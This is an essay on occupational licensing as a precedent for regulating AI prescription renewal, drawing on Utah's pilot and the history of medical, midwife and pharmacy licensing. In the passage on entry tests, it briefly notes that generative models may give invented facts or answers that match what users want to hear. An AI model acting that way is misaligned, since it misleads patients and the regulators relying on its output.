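# Occupational licensing as a precedent for restricting what AI systems may do

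## What a license restricts, and three ways to restrict an AI system

Occupational licensing makes it illegal to do certain kinds of work without government authorization. In the United States, states issue most licenses. Each license belongs to an individual worker, who usually has to pass an exam or prove competence in some other way. About one in five U.S. workers holds one, according to *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025). Physicians, pharmacists, lawyers and many engineers work under such rules. Legislators wrote these rules assuming that humans would do the work. Software can now do some of it, so governments have to decide whether to apply the existing prohibitions to AI or write new rules about AI models and AI products.

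Prescription renewal is a useful case for comparing the options because it is a small act that most people have needed. Suppose a patient has taken amlodipine, a common drug for high blood pressure, for two years, and the prescription has run out. An AI system confirms the patient's identity, reads the label on the old bottle, and asks about side effects, other medicines and new illnesses. It then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. These steps follow a proposal by the company Doctronic in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the basis of a state pilot that began in January 2026. Doctronic told Medical Economics (2026) that a renewal like this one takes little clinical judgment but "still requires review and approval," and the law has to settle whose approval is enough.

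### Three rules for one renewal

A model-based rule applies because of some property of the AI model itself, such as the computation used to train it or its measured capabilities. For example, a law might cover every model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and require its developer to test for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. If the renewal system runs on a model above that threshold, the developer must meet those requirements, but the law imposes no duties specific to renewing amlodipine. The developer would have the same duties if the model wrote only advertising copy, and the law would not cover a small model built only to renew prescriptions. Such a rule may be acceptable where the danger comes with the model's capabilities, as with help in making weapons, but it does little to ensure that a patient gets the right tablets.

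A use-case-based rule applies to an AI system because of the purpose or sector for which someone sells or deploys it. The United States regulates medical software this way. A product becomes a medical device largely because of what its maker intends it to do, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then oversees it. The maker of a product that renews prescriptions would have to convince the FDA that it is safe and effective for that purpose.

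Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks this framework suits software with one narrow job, such as reading CT scans, because testers can measure its performance on a finite set of tasks. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he argues that it fits much less well when a single model can interpret lab results, set doses and counsel patients. The same problem arises outside medicine. Because a general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, its maker does not fix its use in advance, and a regulator who starts from the intended use may not find one.

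An act-based rule forbids a defined act unless the law authorizes it, regardless of who or what performs the act or what the toolmaker intended. For the blood pressure patient, the act is authorizing the renewal. The size of the model and how it is marketed make no difference. If the software only drafts the renewal, and a doctor considers the draft and signs it, the doctor has prescribed and the rule is satisfied. If the software's decision goes straight to the pharmacy, someone needs an authorization that covers that decision.

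Rules about use cases and rules about acts often cover the same products, but they can differ when a product's purpose doesn't match the act it performs. Suppose a clinic buys a general office assistant, sold for email and scheduling, and a receptionist uses it to work through a backlog of prescription renewal requests. Although the vendor did not sell the assistant for medical use, a use-case rule might still reach the clinic if it covers those who deploy a system as well as those who sell it. The regulator would first have to establish what the clinic was using the assistant for. Under an act-based rule, the regulator needs to know only whether an unauthorized renewal reached the pharmacy. Conversely, a use-case rule could well cover an app that is sold for managing blood pressure and that reminds patients to take their tablets and charts their readings. An act-based rule on prescribing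 would not cover the app, because it doesn't prescribe anything.

Prescribing is a favorable example for the act-based approach because it happens at a definite moment, leaves a record, and goes through a pharmacist before the patient gets the drug. The consumer group Public Citizen points out that, without Utah's waiver, a drug dispensed without a licensed practitioner's prescription would count as misbranded, and selling it would be a crime. Few other acts have such a checkpoint. Advice, for instance, is given in private, and it is hard to say exactly where general information ends and advice begins.

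### License, certification, registration

A license, in the strict sense, is legal permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids, and the state usually grants it after proof of competence. People also use the word loosely for certification and registration. Under certification, anyone may do the work, but the state allows only certified people to use the job title. Under registration, practitioners must notify the state that they practice, but they don't have to pass a test of competence. Vermont's legislature made the same distinctions in *Definitions* (Vermont Statutes Online).

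American states have applied all three to massage. Forty-five of them license massage therapists, according to the American Massage Therapy Association's notice *House Bill 623 Introduced to Establish Statewide Licensure in Vermont* (2026). In those states, an untrained person who sells massages breaks the law, whatever title they use.

California state law lets someone without a certificate sell massages, but not use the title "certified massage therapist." A private nonprofit council, CAMTC, issues the certificate, which the California Legislature's *Identified Issues, Background, and Recommendations* (2025) describes as voluntary at state level. Since January 2026, applicants no longer have to pass an exam, according to CAMTC's *School Newsletter* (2025). But just over half of California's cities require the certificate, according to *State Legislation*, from AMTA's California chapter,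 so in those cities it works much like a license.

Vermont takes the lightest approach. It requires people to register before practicing massage, according to the Vermont Statutes Online's *Prohibitions*, but does not require standardized training. Anyone who practices unregistered faces the state's penalties for unauthorized practice, according to the Vermont Statutes Online's *Unauthorized practice*.

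A government could treat the blood pressure system in any of these ways. Under licensing, no software could renew the amlodipine until someone had obtained permission for the software to do so. Under certification, any software could renew it, but only a system that had passed the state's tests could carry a label such as "certified prescriber," and patients could decide how much the label mattered to them. Under registration, the company would file its name and a description of the service and then start work. The state would know whom to contact if something went wrong, but it would know little else about the service.

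### The parts of a licensing system

Every licensing system starts from a reserved act, which the law defines and forbids to everyone except those authorized to perform it. The Utah Code defines the practice of medicine to include diagnosing, treating and prescribing for any human disease or condition. Its parallel definition for osteopathic physicians, who train in separate schools, covers doing these things "by any means." This wording makes the choice of tool irrelevant, whether or not the legislature had software in mind.

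The next part of a license is the entry test, which may be graduation from an approved program, an examination, or both. Bressman explains that state medical boards rely on fairly uniform requirements because national bodies accredit the medical schools and set the examinations. Such tests are proxies. When a candidate passes a pharmacology exam, the regulator infers a good deal of other competence that the exam did not measure. Bressman doubts that this inference holds for AI. A generative model can do very well on exam questions and still produce invented facts, answers that match what users want to hear, or results that vary unpredictably from one case to the next, so a test for software would have to look for those faults directly.

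A successful candidate receives a scope of practice, which lists the acts that the license allows and the conditions on them. The scopes of different occupations can overlap. The Vermont Statutes Online's *Exemptions* lists more than a dozen occupations, from physicians and nurses to barbers, whose members may give massages as part of their customary duties without registering as massage therapists. A scope can also be very narrow. An AI system that could renew amlodipine for 90 days, but not change the dose or start a new drug, would have a narrower scope than any physician's.

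A licensing board, often made up of practitioners, grants, suspends and revokes licenses. Its formal powers vary. Utah's medical board has an advisory role to the state's Division of Professional Licensing and its parent, the Department of Commerce, as the department reminded board members in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Some states also reserve seats for outsiders. Vermont law defines a "public member" as someone with no financial interest in the profession except as a consumer.

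A licensing board can discipline licensed practitioners by putting them on probation, restricting what they may do, or suspending or revoking their licenses. It can act on poor work that breaks no criminal law, and the threat is serious because practitioners depend on their licenses for income.

People without a license have none to lose, so a licensing system also needs a penalty for them. Unauthorized practice is the offense of performing a reserved act without the required license. The Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* applies the offense to "any person" who practices a licensed profession without a license, and to anyone who continues practicing after a suspension or revocation. For osteopathic medicine, the offense was a third degree felony under the Utah Code's *Penalties for unlawful and unprofessional conduct* (2006). The word "person" raises a problem when software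 sends a prescription renewal, because a prosecutor would have to find a human being or a company to charge.

Governments sometimes test lifting these prohibitions through a supervised pilot, often called a sandbox, which permits a reserved act for a limited time under relaxed rules, with reporting to a regulator. Utah's renewal program is one, and the state has since added three more AI pilots in health care, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

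### Why reserve an act at all

The usual defense of licensing starts from the premise that buyers can't judge the quality of a service. A patient whose prescription is renewed can't tell whether the prescriber, human or AI, checked for dangerous interactions first. Experience doesn't help much, because most careless renewals do no harm and patients don't notice the strokes that careful ones prevent. Buyers who can't tell good work from bad have no reason to pay more for good work, so careful practitioners lose business to careless ones.

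On its own, this argument supports something weaker than a license. A trustworthy label would solve the information problem and still let people risk using a cheaper provider without the label. Carollo and colleagues also note that less restrictive policies may be enough to correct a market failure, even though licensing has become the default.

The case for outright prohibition is stronger where mistakes harm people who did not choose the provider, or where nobody can undo the harm. Lisinopril, another common blood pressure drug and one on Doctronic's list, can injure or kill a fetus. Someone needs to ask whether a patient has become pregnant since the last prescription before issuing the next one, because a refund or a lawsuit afterward cannot undo the harm. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical board, told the Associated Press that he often finds after six months that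 a patient's situation has changed, so a drug that was right before may no longer be right (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He was speaking only for himself.

Licensing also makes practitioners answerable for their conduct. A court can order compensation, but only after an injury, and only if the victim sues and the defendant can pay. A regulator can take away a bad practitioner's license before the next patient arrives. The license works a little like a deposit that its holder forfeits for bad conduct.

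All of these arguments are convenient for people who already hold licenses, as critics have always said. In a simple model described by Carollo and colleagues, licensing raises the cost of entering an occupation, which reduces the number of workers. It may also improve the average quality of the service, which increases demand. Both effects raise the wages of people already in the occupation, so they have reason to support a licensing law even when it does society more harm than good. The extreme case is capture, in which a regulated group controls its regulator for the group's own benefit. A board of practitioners is easily suspected of this because its members judge newcomers who will compete with them.

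The massage notice is a mild example. The practitioners' own association wants Vermont to license massage and gives public protection as the reason. It also gives a reason unrelated to keeping rivals out, which is that the Department of Veterans Affairs requires its massage providers to hold licenses, so Vermont's veterans go without. With AI, the accusation of self-interest has become blunter. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes state licensing of AI medical services, told the Associated Press that resistance comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Those fears may well be real, but they have no bearing on whether lisinopril is dangerous in pregnancy. Carollo and colleagues found signs of both motives, protecting the public and keeping rivals out, in the history of American licensing, and they stress that the two can coexist.

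### Who would hold the license

A doctor who renews an amlodipine prescription makes the decision, holds the license and suffers if the board revokes it. Software separates these roles, so a legislature that wants to require a license for renewals has at least four candidates to hold it.

A regulator could license the AI system itself. Bressman argues that generative models work more like clinicians than like devices, and so favors licensing them, with tests of competence before practice and surveillance afterward. The regulator would then have to decide when an updated model is still the same licensee. Vermont defines a license as an "individual, nontransferable authorization," and "individual" is hard to apply to software that runs in thousands of copies.

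The developer is another possibility. It can correct a fault in every copy at once, and it knows the most about how the model behaves in testing. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a clinic is using it to renew prescriptions.

The deploying firm chooses the list of drugs, deals with the patients and hears their complaints. Permission for a firm would look more like a business license, which attaches to an establishment, than an occupational license. Utah gave its permission to Doctronic, which built and operates the renewal system. Doctronic may not transfer that permission to another company without the state's written consent.

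Or the license could stay where it is now, with a supervising human. A doctor would answer for the renewals that the software makes, and the legislature would have to decide whether the doctor must read every renewal before it goes out, check a sample each month, or only be named as the prescriber. Utah's agreement allows a clinician to do only the last of these and never deal with the patient, and the Division of Professional Licensing has promised not to discipline a clinician for that alone.

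## Medicine: from an open market to a crime of unlicensed practice, 1760 to the 1930s

Most of the United States did not limit prescribing drugs to license holders until the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Before that, anyone could open an office, take the title "Dr." and treat whoever agreed to it. Some governments had tried to control who practiced. In 1760, for example, New York's colonial assembly required people who practiced medicine or surgery in New York City to pass an examination before public officials, and set a fine of five pounds for those who didn't. After independence, though, the states that wanted licensed doctors mostly let the doctors' own societies choose them, and gave the license very little force.

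### Licenses that left the act open

By 1830 several states had authorized their medical societies to issue licenses, according to the historian James Mohr in *Tell Me Mohr*, an excerpt from his book on the origins of medical licensing. The legislatures set no criteria for these licenses and, in Mohr's account, refused to punish people who practiced without one. A few states let license holders sue patients for unpaid fees, which unlicensed doctors could not do, but licenses gave no other advantage.

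This handicap mattered little in practice. At any given time, patients had not paid between half and two-thirds of their bills, but suits for fees rarely succeeded even for licensed doctors, and a healer who asked for cash in advance lost nothing. Since the license also cost money, fewer and fewer doctors got one.

Wright (2025), in *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War*, describes somewhat tougher laws. He reviewed more than 15,000 state laws passed between 1788 and 1868 and found that some states fined unlicensed practitioners as well as denying them access to the courts. From 1841, for example, an unlicensed dentist in Alabama risked a $50 fine. The statutes don't show whether anyone collected these fines, so the two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Both historians agree that the system soon collapsed.

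Most states that had authorized society licenses withdrew them before the Civil War. Much of the pressure came from rival schools of medicine. Regulars, as they called themselves, ran the societies and made up between two-thirds and three-quarters of the country's physicians. They followed the older medical schools, which drew on the Greek idea that illness is an imbalance of bodily fluids, and they treated it with bleeding and violent purges. Thomsonians told people to be their own doctors, with the help of a few herbs. Homeopaths gave tiny doses of substances that would cause similar symptoms in a healthy person, and Eclectics used whatever seemed to work as long as it wasn't a toxic mineral. None of these rivals wanted Regulars to decide who counted as a doctor. Georgia dropped its 1825 licensing law, then brought it back in 1847 with an exception for graduates of a botanical medical college.

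The Regulars also had poor results. Their rivals' teas and tinctures probably did little good, but patients could rest while they recovered, whereas purging weakened people who were already ill. Homeopaths had the better record in the epidemics of the 1840s and 1850s. Regulars blamed their defeats on popular hostility to monopolies, elites and book learning. Mohr gives this some weight, but he thinks the main reason was that legislators had no objective standard on which to base an exclusive license, because nobody could show that Regular training led to better outcomes.

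Wright reaches a similar conclusion and compares medicine with ship piloting, which governments continued to license through the same decades. Bad pilots wrecked ships, so people could see the connection between skill and outcome, and port wardens in New York could examine candidates who had already served five years as apprentices and three as deputies. Medicine had no equivalent examiner, or at least none whom the other schools of medicine would accept.

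Britain's Parliament chose a different remedy in the Medical Act of 1858, which set up a national council to keep a single register of qualified practitioners so that the public could tell them from unqualified ones. Anyone who falsely claimed to be registered, or falsely used a title such as "physician," risked a fine of up to £20. Only registered practitioners could sue for fees, hold most public medical posts or sign official medical certificates. But the Act did not forbid anyone to treat the sick, so an herbalist who made no false claims committed no offense. Despite its name, the register amounted to certification with some privileges attached. The Act also addressed the quarrel between schools of medicine by letting the government stop any examining body that tried to make candidates accept or reject a particular theory.

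### West Virginia makes it a crime

After the Civil War the Regulars, by now organized nationally through the American Medical Association (AMA), went back to the state legislatures. They wanted licensing criteria that favored scientific training, and criminal penalties for anyone who practiced without a license. In 1877 Illinois required a license of anyone practicing medicine "in any of its departments" and created a State Board of Health to examine people without a recognized diploma. A year later the board estimated that at least 1,400 non-graduates had been forced out of the state, though it was judging its own success. Other states copied the Illinois law (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*).

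West Virginia followed in March 1882 with what Mohr calls the first restrictive medical license law that a state effectively put into practice. Illinois's law was arguably the first, but West Virginia's reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which settled for every other state whether such laws were constitutional.

The law offered three ways to qualify. Graduates of a "reputable medical college" could present their diplomas to the State Board of Health. People who had practiced in West Virginia continuously for the ten years before March 8, 1881 could swear an affidavit saying so. Anyone else could take an examination before members of the board. The resulting certificate was a license in the strict sense, because practicing medicine, surgery or obstetrics without it became a misdemeanor. The penalty was a fine of $50 to $500, one to twelve months in the county jail, or both.

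Regular physicians had lobbied hard for this. Mohr describes West Virginia's Regulars as among the most determined in the country, and it helped them that political power in the new state was unusually concentrated. George Baird, a physician and former mayor of Wheeling, was instrumental in getting the Board of Health created and then served on it, where he could help decide which colleges were reputable.

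Frank Dent had practiced in the town of Newburg since 1876, six years rather than the required ten. He had a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati, but the board members for his district returned it because the college did not meet the board's definition of reputable. Dent did not take the examination. He went on treating patients, and a jury convicted him of unlicensed practice, for which he received the minimum sentence of $50 and costs. Nobody disputed that he had performed the reserved act, since he agreed that he had prescribed for the sick and put "M.D." after his name. Under the British Act, he could have kept treating patients, though he could have lost the right to use the letters and to sue for his fees.

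The West Virginia Supreme Court upheld the law in *State of West Virginia v. Dent* (1884). Dent then argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the state had taken away his profession, his family's only support, without the due process of law that the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees.

Justice Stephen Field, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), accepted part of this. He agreed that the right to continue in a profession is often worth a great deal and that a state may not take it away arbitrarily. But he held that a state may set conditions that protect the public from ignorance, incapacity and fraud. He considered a required qualification valid, however strict, if it is appropriate to the profession and people can attain it by reasonable study. He contrasted this with an earlier case, in which Missouri had made lawyers, teachers and clergy swear that they had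 never committed certain acts or held certain sympathies. The oath was a punishment rather than a test of fitness, because many of those acts had nothing to do with fitness for the work.

Field then explained why medicine needed a license. Anyone may have to consult a physician, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications" of one, so patients must rely on the assurance that a license gives. This information argument for licensing justifies only a label on its own. Field went further and said that nobody has a right to practice medicine without the necessary learning and skill. He added that states could impose new conditions on practicing doctors as medical knowledge advanced.

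He did not ask whether licensed doctors cured more patients than unlicensed ones. That question would have been awkward for the profession, because AMA delegates had formally endorsed therapeutic bleeding until 1881, the year before West Virginia passed its law. He also did not examine how the board had judged Dent's college. He wrote that the state courts would surely provide a remedy if a board refused someone unfairly, and that Dent had little ground to complain of unfairness because he had never taken the examination. The decision gave legislatures wide freedom to choose their requirements and boards nearly as much freedom to apply them.

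### Raising the standard through the schools

The value of a diploma requirement depends on the quality of the schools, and many nineteenth-century medical schools were very bad. *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019) describes Harvard's medical school in 1869, which admitted anyone who paid. One professor suggested that more than half the students could not write. The course was two four-month terms of lectures, and students graduated by passing five of nine five-minute oral quizzes. Elsewhere the faculty often owned the school and lived on the fees, so they lost money whenever they turned a student away.

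Reform began in the better medical schools. Harvard lengthened its course and added laboratory work in the 1870s, and in 1893 Johns Hopkins opened a medical school that required a bachelor's degree for admission. The states followed, and by 1900 all of them regulated physicians in some way, but only 22 required both a diploma and an examination, and six accepted any diploma.

The AMA then used state licensing to discipline the schools. It set up a Council on Medical Education in 1904, surveyed the schools in 1906 and graded them A, B or C. By 1914, 31 states refused to license graduates of C schools. In effect, a private association of physicians was now deciding which schools' graduates could legally practice in most of the country. Critics could call this regulatory capture, although the worst schools probably deserved their grades.

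In 1908 the council suggested that the Carnegie Foundation commission an outside study, and the foundation hired the educator Abraham Flexner. His 1910 report described the great majority of American medical schools as low in quality and a few as frauds. *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution* (Schmick 2022) reports that he recommended closing all but 28 schools. The number of schools fell by 40 percent between 1905 and 1915, through closures and mergers. The decline had started before Flexner's report, though he often gets the credit or blame for it. Moehling and colleagues found that the number of new graduates peaked at 5,700 in 1906 and fell to 2,700 in 1921.

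Many of the medical schools closed for lack of money. Scientific medicine needed laboratories, hospital wards and salaried professors, and student fees could not cover them. In 1913 Johns Hopkins spent $110,000 on full-time departments of medicine, surgery and pediatrics, and patients' fees paid for only $10,000 of that. Schools that could not find a rich donor or a university to join had little choice but to close.

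Patients may have benefited from the closure of medical schools. *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares American counties between 1900 and 1930 by their exposure to the closures, based on each closed school's distance, number of graduates and closing date. Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of physicians per person by 4 percent, yet infant mortality fell by 8 percent and mortality among everyone else by 4 percent. Clay and colleagues suggest that having fewer poorly trained doctors saved lives. If so, the finding supports higher standards but counts against the early licenses, because many states had been willing to license those schools' graduates.

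### Who lost their place

The new standards fell more heavily on Black students. Flexner counted seven medical schools for them and thought only two worth keeping, Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville. Only those two survived the first wave of closures, according to Washington University School of Medicine's *1910*. Most other medical schools admitted few Black students or none, so the closures removed most of the places open to them. Flexner did want Black doctors, partly because he feared that white people would catch tuberculosis and hookworm from Black neighbors.

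Women had made progress in medicine before the reforms. In 1900 they were 6 percent of American doctors and 18 percent of doctors in Boston. By 1940 the national share had dropped to 4 percent, and it did not regain its 1900 level until after 1960. The number of women physicians rose from 7,387 in 1900 to 7,708 in 1940, while the profession as a whole grew by more than 30,000.

Moehling and colleagues assembled a record of every American medical school from 1893 to 1940 to find out why. Part of the reason was that women-only schools closed. In 1895 eight of them taught 41 percent of all women medical students, and after 1918 only the one in Pennsylvania was left. Coeducational schools with many women also closed more often than others, apparently because they were small and poor. After accounting for resources and rigor, Moehling and colleagues found no evidence that having many women students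 made a school more likely to close.

That explanation doesn't work for the schools that survived. When one of them began to require two years of college before admission, the share of women among its students fell by about two percentage points, from a base of around 5 percent. Lack of preparation doesn't explain the drop. At the University of Michigan between 1923 and 1926, 85 percent of the women entering medical school had a bachelor's degree, against 44 percent of the men. Northwestern, which readmitted women in 1926, took only four a year, because students dissected in teams of four and the school thought mixed teams improper. Moehling and colleagues had no records of who applied, so they could not test directly for discrimination, but they think it likely. With fewer competitors, a school could turn away good women students without losing much.

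State law was often not the immediate cause, because many schools raised their requirements before their states did. A study that looked only at the dates of licensing laws would miss most of the effect. Hospitals mattered too, since some schools and states came to require an internship. Healthy Maryland's *University of Maryland Celebrates 100 Years of Admitting Women* quotes Flexner as writing that if the women's colleges closed, hospitals must offer women internships on the same terms as men. Most hospitals did not. When a license depends on private schools and hospitals, their prejudices affect who can get one, even if the statute treats everyone alike.

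### The midwives

None of this shows that licensing itself improved health. Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which the economists Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim compared the strictness of states' physician licensing rules with death rates. Stricter states had fewer deaths in childbirth, but Law and Kim had data on maternal deaths only for 1920 and 1930 and could not rule out other causes. The evidence on midwives is better.

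In 1900 doctors attended about half of American births and midwives most of the rest, usually in the mother's home. About 700 women died for every 100,000 live births, nearly half of them from puerperal fever, an infection of the reproductive tract. Doctors and health officials blamed midwives, though studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors overused forceps and carried infections from their other patients. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery, and others proposed licensing and supervising it. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political power to resist.

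Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to require midwives to have a license. They did so at different times, and Anderson and colleagues used the differences in timing. If licensing saves lives, deaths should fall in a state after it adopts a law, relative to states that have not changed their laws over the same years. They copied out annual death counts from Census Bureau volumes for 1900 to 1940 and estimated an equation of this form:

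ln(M) = a + b·L + c·X + state effect + year effect + error

M is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in a given state and year. L is 1 if the state required a license that year and 0 if it didn't. X covers other factors that might matter, such as the state's population, rules for physicians and public health spending. The state effect accounts for permanent differences in risk between states, and the year effect accounts for changes that reached the whole country at once, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. The coefficient b is the remaining change in M associated with requiring a license.

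In the simplest version, b was −0.076, or a fall in maternal deaths of about 7 percent. The estimate stayed between 7 and 8 percent as Anderson and colleagues added controls. It covers all mothers, including those who had a doctor. If midwives attended 40 percent of births and the laws affected only those births, deaths among midwives' patients fell by about 18 percent.

The fall in maternal deaths probably wasn't caused by other improvements in hygiene that happened to coincide with these laws. Those improvements should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth, which did not fall. Maternal deaths were not already falling before a law took effect. Doctors and midwives sometimes hid a maternal death under another cause, but the causes they typically used did not become more common after licensing. Separate data on 539 cities and towns from 1900 to 1917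 showed a similar fall of 6.7 percent when the analysis allowed each place its own trend, and about 20 percent when it did not.

The result for infants is weaker. Infant mortality fell by only 2.6 percent across the states, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero, and did not change in the city data. Deaths fell more, by 9.6 percent, among nonwhite infants, whose mothers used midwives far more often. Deaths from diarrhea among city children under two also fell. But Anderson and colleagues consider the infant findings less definitive because health departments were also promoting breastfeeding and cleaning up the milk supply in these years.

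The laws seem to have worked because safe midwifery, as officials then understood it, consisted of a short list of rules. In South Carolina a midwife learned simple cleanliness and, above all, what not to do, then attended four births while a public health nurse watched. North Carolina taught midwives to recognize danger signals and when to call a doctor. Several states forbade midwives to use forceps or give drugs. The license thus allowed a narrow scope of practice and carried a duty to refer difficult cases. In that respect it was closer to a permit for an AI system to renew one blood pressure drug than to a physician's license.

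Even the least demanding midwifery laws, which required only basic instruction from a nurse or county health officer, were associated with a fall of about 5 percent in maternal deaths. Requiring an examination had no measurable additional effect. Requiring graduation from a midwifery school may have reduced deaths further, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. A regulator who knows which few errors kill people can apparently do a lot of good with a simple requirement. Legislators in the 1840s could not have written one for physicians, because the Regulars' training did not reliably make patients safer. There is also less to gain from stricter rules where a license already exists. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of Air Force recruits that found those from states with strict dental licensing had no better teeth than the rest.

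Whether the prohibition was necessary is less clear. The states that required licenses also taught the midwives, and the teaching might have saved as many lives without a threat of prosecution. Some evidence suggests that enforcement mattered. Deaths fell more in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly, than in the countryside, where the fall was too small to distinguish from zero. But most of the benefit appeared in states with larger Black populations, including several Southern states whose laws required little more than basic instruction.

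The data also don't show what harm the laws did. The number of women who told the census they were midwives did not fall after licensing, and may have risen slightly. But the census largely missed the untrained relatives and neighbors who attended a birth or two each year, so nobody knows how many of them stopped, or who helped the women they would have attended.

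## Pharmacy: restricting access to dangerous products through licensed people, 1868 to 1951

Pharmacy laws restrict the sale of particular substances, which are easier to identify than the practice of medicine. A court could convict a grocer of selling strychnine if it knew what was in the packet and that the grocer was not a registered chemist, but to convict someone of unlicensed doctoring it had to decide whether the defendant's conduct amounted to treating the sick. Under pharmacy laws, a licensed person controls who gets the restricted substance. By 1951 American law required two licensed people for many drugs, one to prescribe and one to dispense.

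### Fifteen poisons

In early Victorian Britain, almost any shop could sell poison. *Free Trade in Poisons* (1847) describes a police superintendent who went to a village store in disguise and asked for two pennyworth of arsenic. The old woman who ran it weighed the arsenic in the scales she used for coffee. Asked whether she marked such packets "poison," she said she couldn't write and that the word would frighten people.

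Parliament restricted arsenic in 1851. The next year it set up a register of pharmacists and reserved the title for people on it, but it refused to give them an exclusive right to sell anything. Burgess (2026), in *Drugs and Criminalisation in Britain, c.1815–c.2000*, traces British drug controls to Victorian fears of murder and accident by poison. Certification did little about either danger, because people could still buy poison from unregistered sellers.

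The Pharmacy Act 1868 named 15 poisons and made it an offense for anyone outside the register to sell them. New entrants had to pass an examination, so the register now worked as a license. The Pharmaceutical Society, the pharmacists' own association, ran the examination. It could also decide which other substances counted as poisons, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Anniversary of the Pharmacy Act*.

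The schedule of poisons had two parts. The stricter part included strychnine, potassium cyanide and ergot, which pharmacists could sell only to buyers they knew or who were introduced by a mutual acquaintance. Opium went into the milder part, where a label with the seller's name and address was usually enough. Chemists had protested that laudanum, a solution of opium in alcohol, made up much of their trade, and early drafts of the bill left opium out altogether. From the start, the list reflected sellers' interests as well as how dangerous the substances were.

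Deaths from opium fell from 6.4 per million people in 1868 to 4.5 in 1869, but by the end of the century they were back at the old level. The improvement lasted longer among children under five, whose death rate fell from 20.5 per million in the mid-1860s to between 6 and 7 in the 1880s. These figures compare only the years before and after the Act. They lack the comparison between places that makes the American evidence on midwives persuasive, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Adults could still buy opium from a chemist without a prescription until 1920.

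The Act forbade any unregistered person to keep a shop selling poisons, but in 1880 the House of Lords held that a company was not a "person" in this sense. A company could therefore own any number of pharmacies if registered chemists made the sales. The British Society for the History of Pharmacy traces the rise of chain chemists to this case.

Farmers found the Act inconvenient because they had to go to a chemist for sheep dip and weedkiller. A government committee proposed letting local traders sell these under a special license, without a pharmacist's training. The medical press opposed the idea, and *The Report of the Parliamentary Committee on Poisons* (1903), an editorial in the journal The Hospital, called it a danger to public safety and wanted only qualified people to sell any poison. In 1908 Parliament sided with the farmers and passed a new Act (text in the Irish Statute Book)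 that in effect created a second license with a much narrower scope.

### American pharmacists ask for a law

American drugstores sold drugs just as freely. According to *The Sale of Poisons* (1858), a customer could buy a dime's worth of laudanum as easily as a loaf of bread. *American Pharmaceutical Associat'n* (1869) summarizes a law that the American Pharmaceutical Association drafted in 1869 for the states to copy. A registered pharmacist or assistant would have to oversee every shop that sold medicines. A board chosen by the governor would examine candidates, and anyone else who sold drugs would face a $50 fine. Sellers would have to record each buyer's name, address and purpose.

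The association said it was responding to a rapid increase in accidents, which it blamed mainly on ignorant and irresponsible druggists. Its members also stood to gain from a law against unqualified competitors. Still, the association sent its draft law to governors and legislatures as one possible method and did not insist on it.

Laws of this kind controlled the seller but left the buyer free to choose. A competent pharmacist could sell a correctly labeled bottle of opium to a customer who meant to die. The suicide of a businessman who bought opium this way prompted *The Sale of Poisonous Drugs* (1881). Prescriptions did little to limit buyers either, even where a chemist insisted on seeing one. *The Abuse of Prescriptions* (1902) describes how British patients repeatedly reused old opiate prescriptions and went to another shop if a chemist became alarmed at the quantity.

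Legislators began to limit refills. *Druggists and the Prescription of Poisons* (1888) reports an Indiana law that allowed one refill of a prescription containing more than a quarter grain of opium or a twentieth of a grain of morphine. After that, the druggist needed a new order from a physician. In 1914 the doctors' association in Britain asked for a similar rule, according to *The Repetition of Prescriptions* (1914). Prescribers would have to state how many times a chemist could dispense a narcotic, and chemists who exceeded that number would face penalties.

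The Harrison Narcotics Act of 1914 introduced the prescription requirement into American federal law. It was formally a tax law that required people who handled opium or coca products to register with the government. Its main effect on patients was that they needed a doctor's prescription for these drugs. Reilly (2006), in *The FDA and Plan B*, calls this the first mandatory class of prescription-only drugs. For the next 24 years, people could buy any other drug in a pharmacy without seeing a doctor.

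### How a labeling exemption created the prescription drug

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid, so it dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* reports that the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 105 people, and an FDA timeline reports 107, many of them children.

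A prescription rule would probably have saved few of them. Temin (1978) points out in *The Evolution of the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry* that the fault lay in the solvent, not the sulfa drug, and neither a doctor nor a pharmacist could have seen it by looking at the bottle. Congress responded by regulating the product, requiring manufacturers to submit new drugs to the FDA before sale so that the agency could stop unsafe ones. It added this requirement to a bill that had been pending since 1933 and passed the result as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938.

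The Act did not require a prescription for any drug. The House committee that recommended it wrote that the bill was "not intended to restrict in any way the availability of drugs for self-medication." Compulsory prescriptions came instead from an exemption to the labeling rules. The Act required every drug label to carry adequate directions for use and warnings of danger, but it also required the Secretary of Agriculture, who then oversaw the FDA, to exempt drugs when this labeling was not necessary to protect public health.

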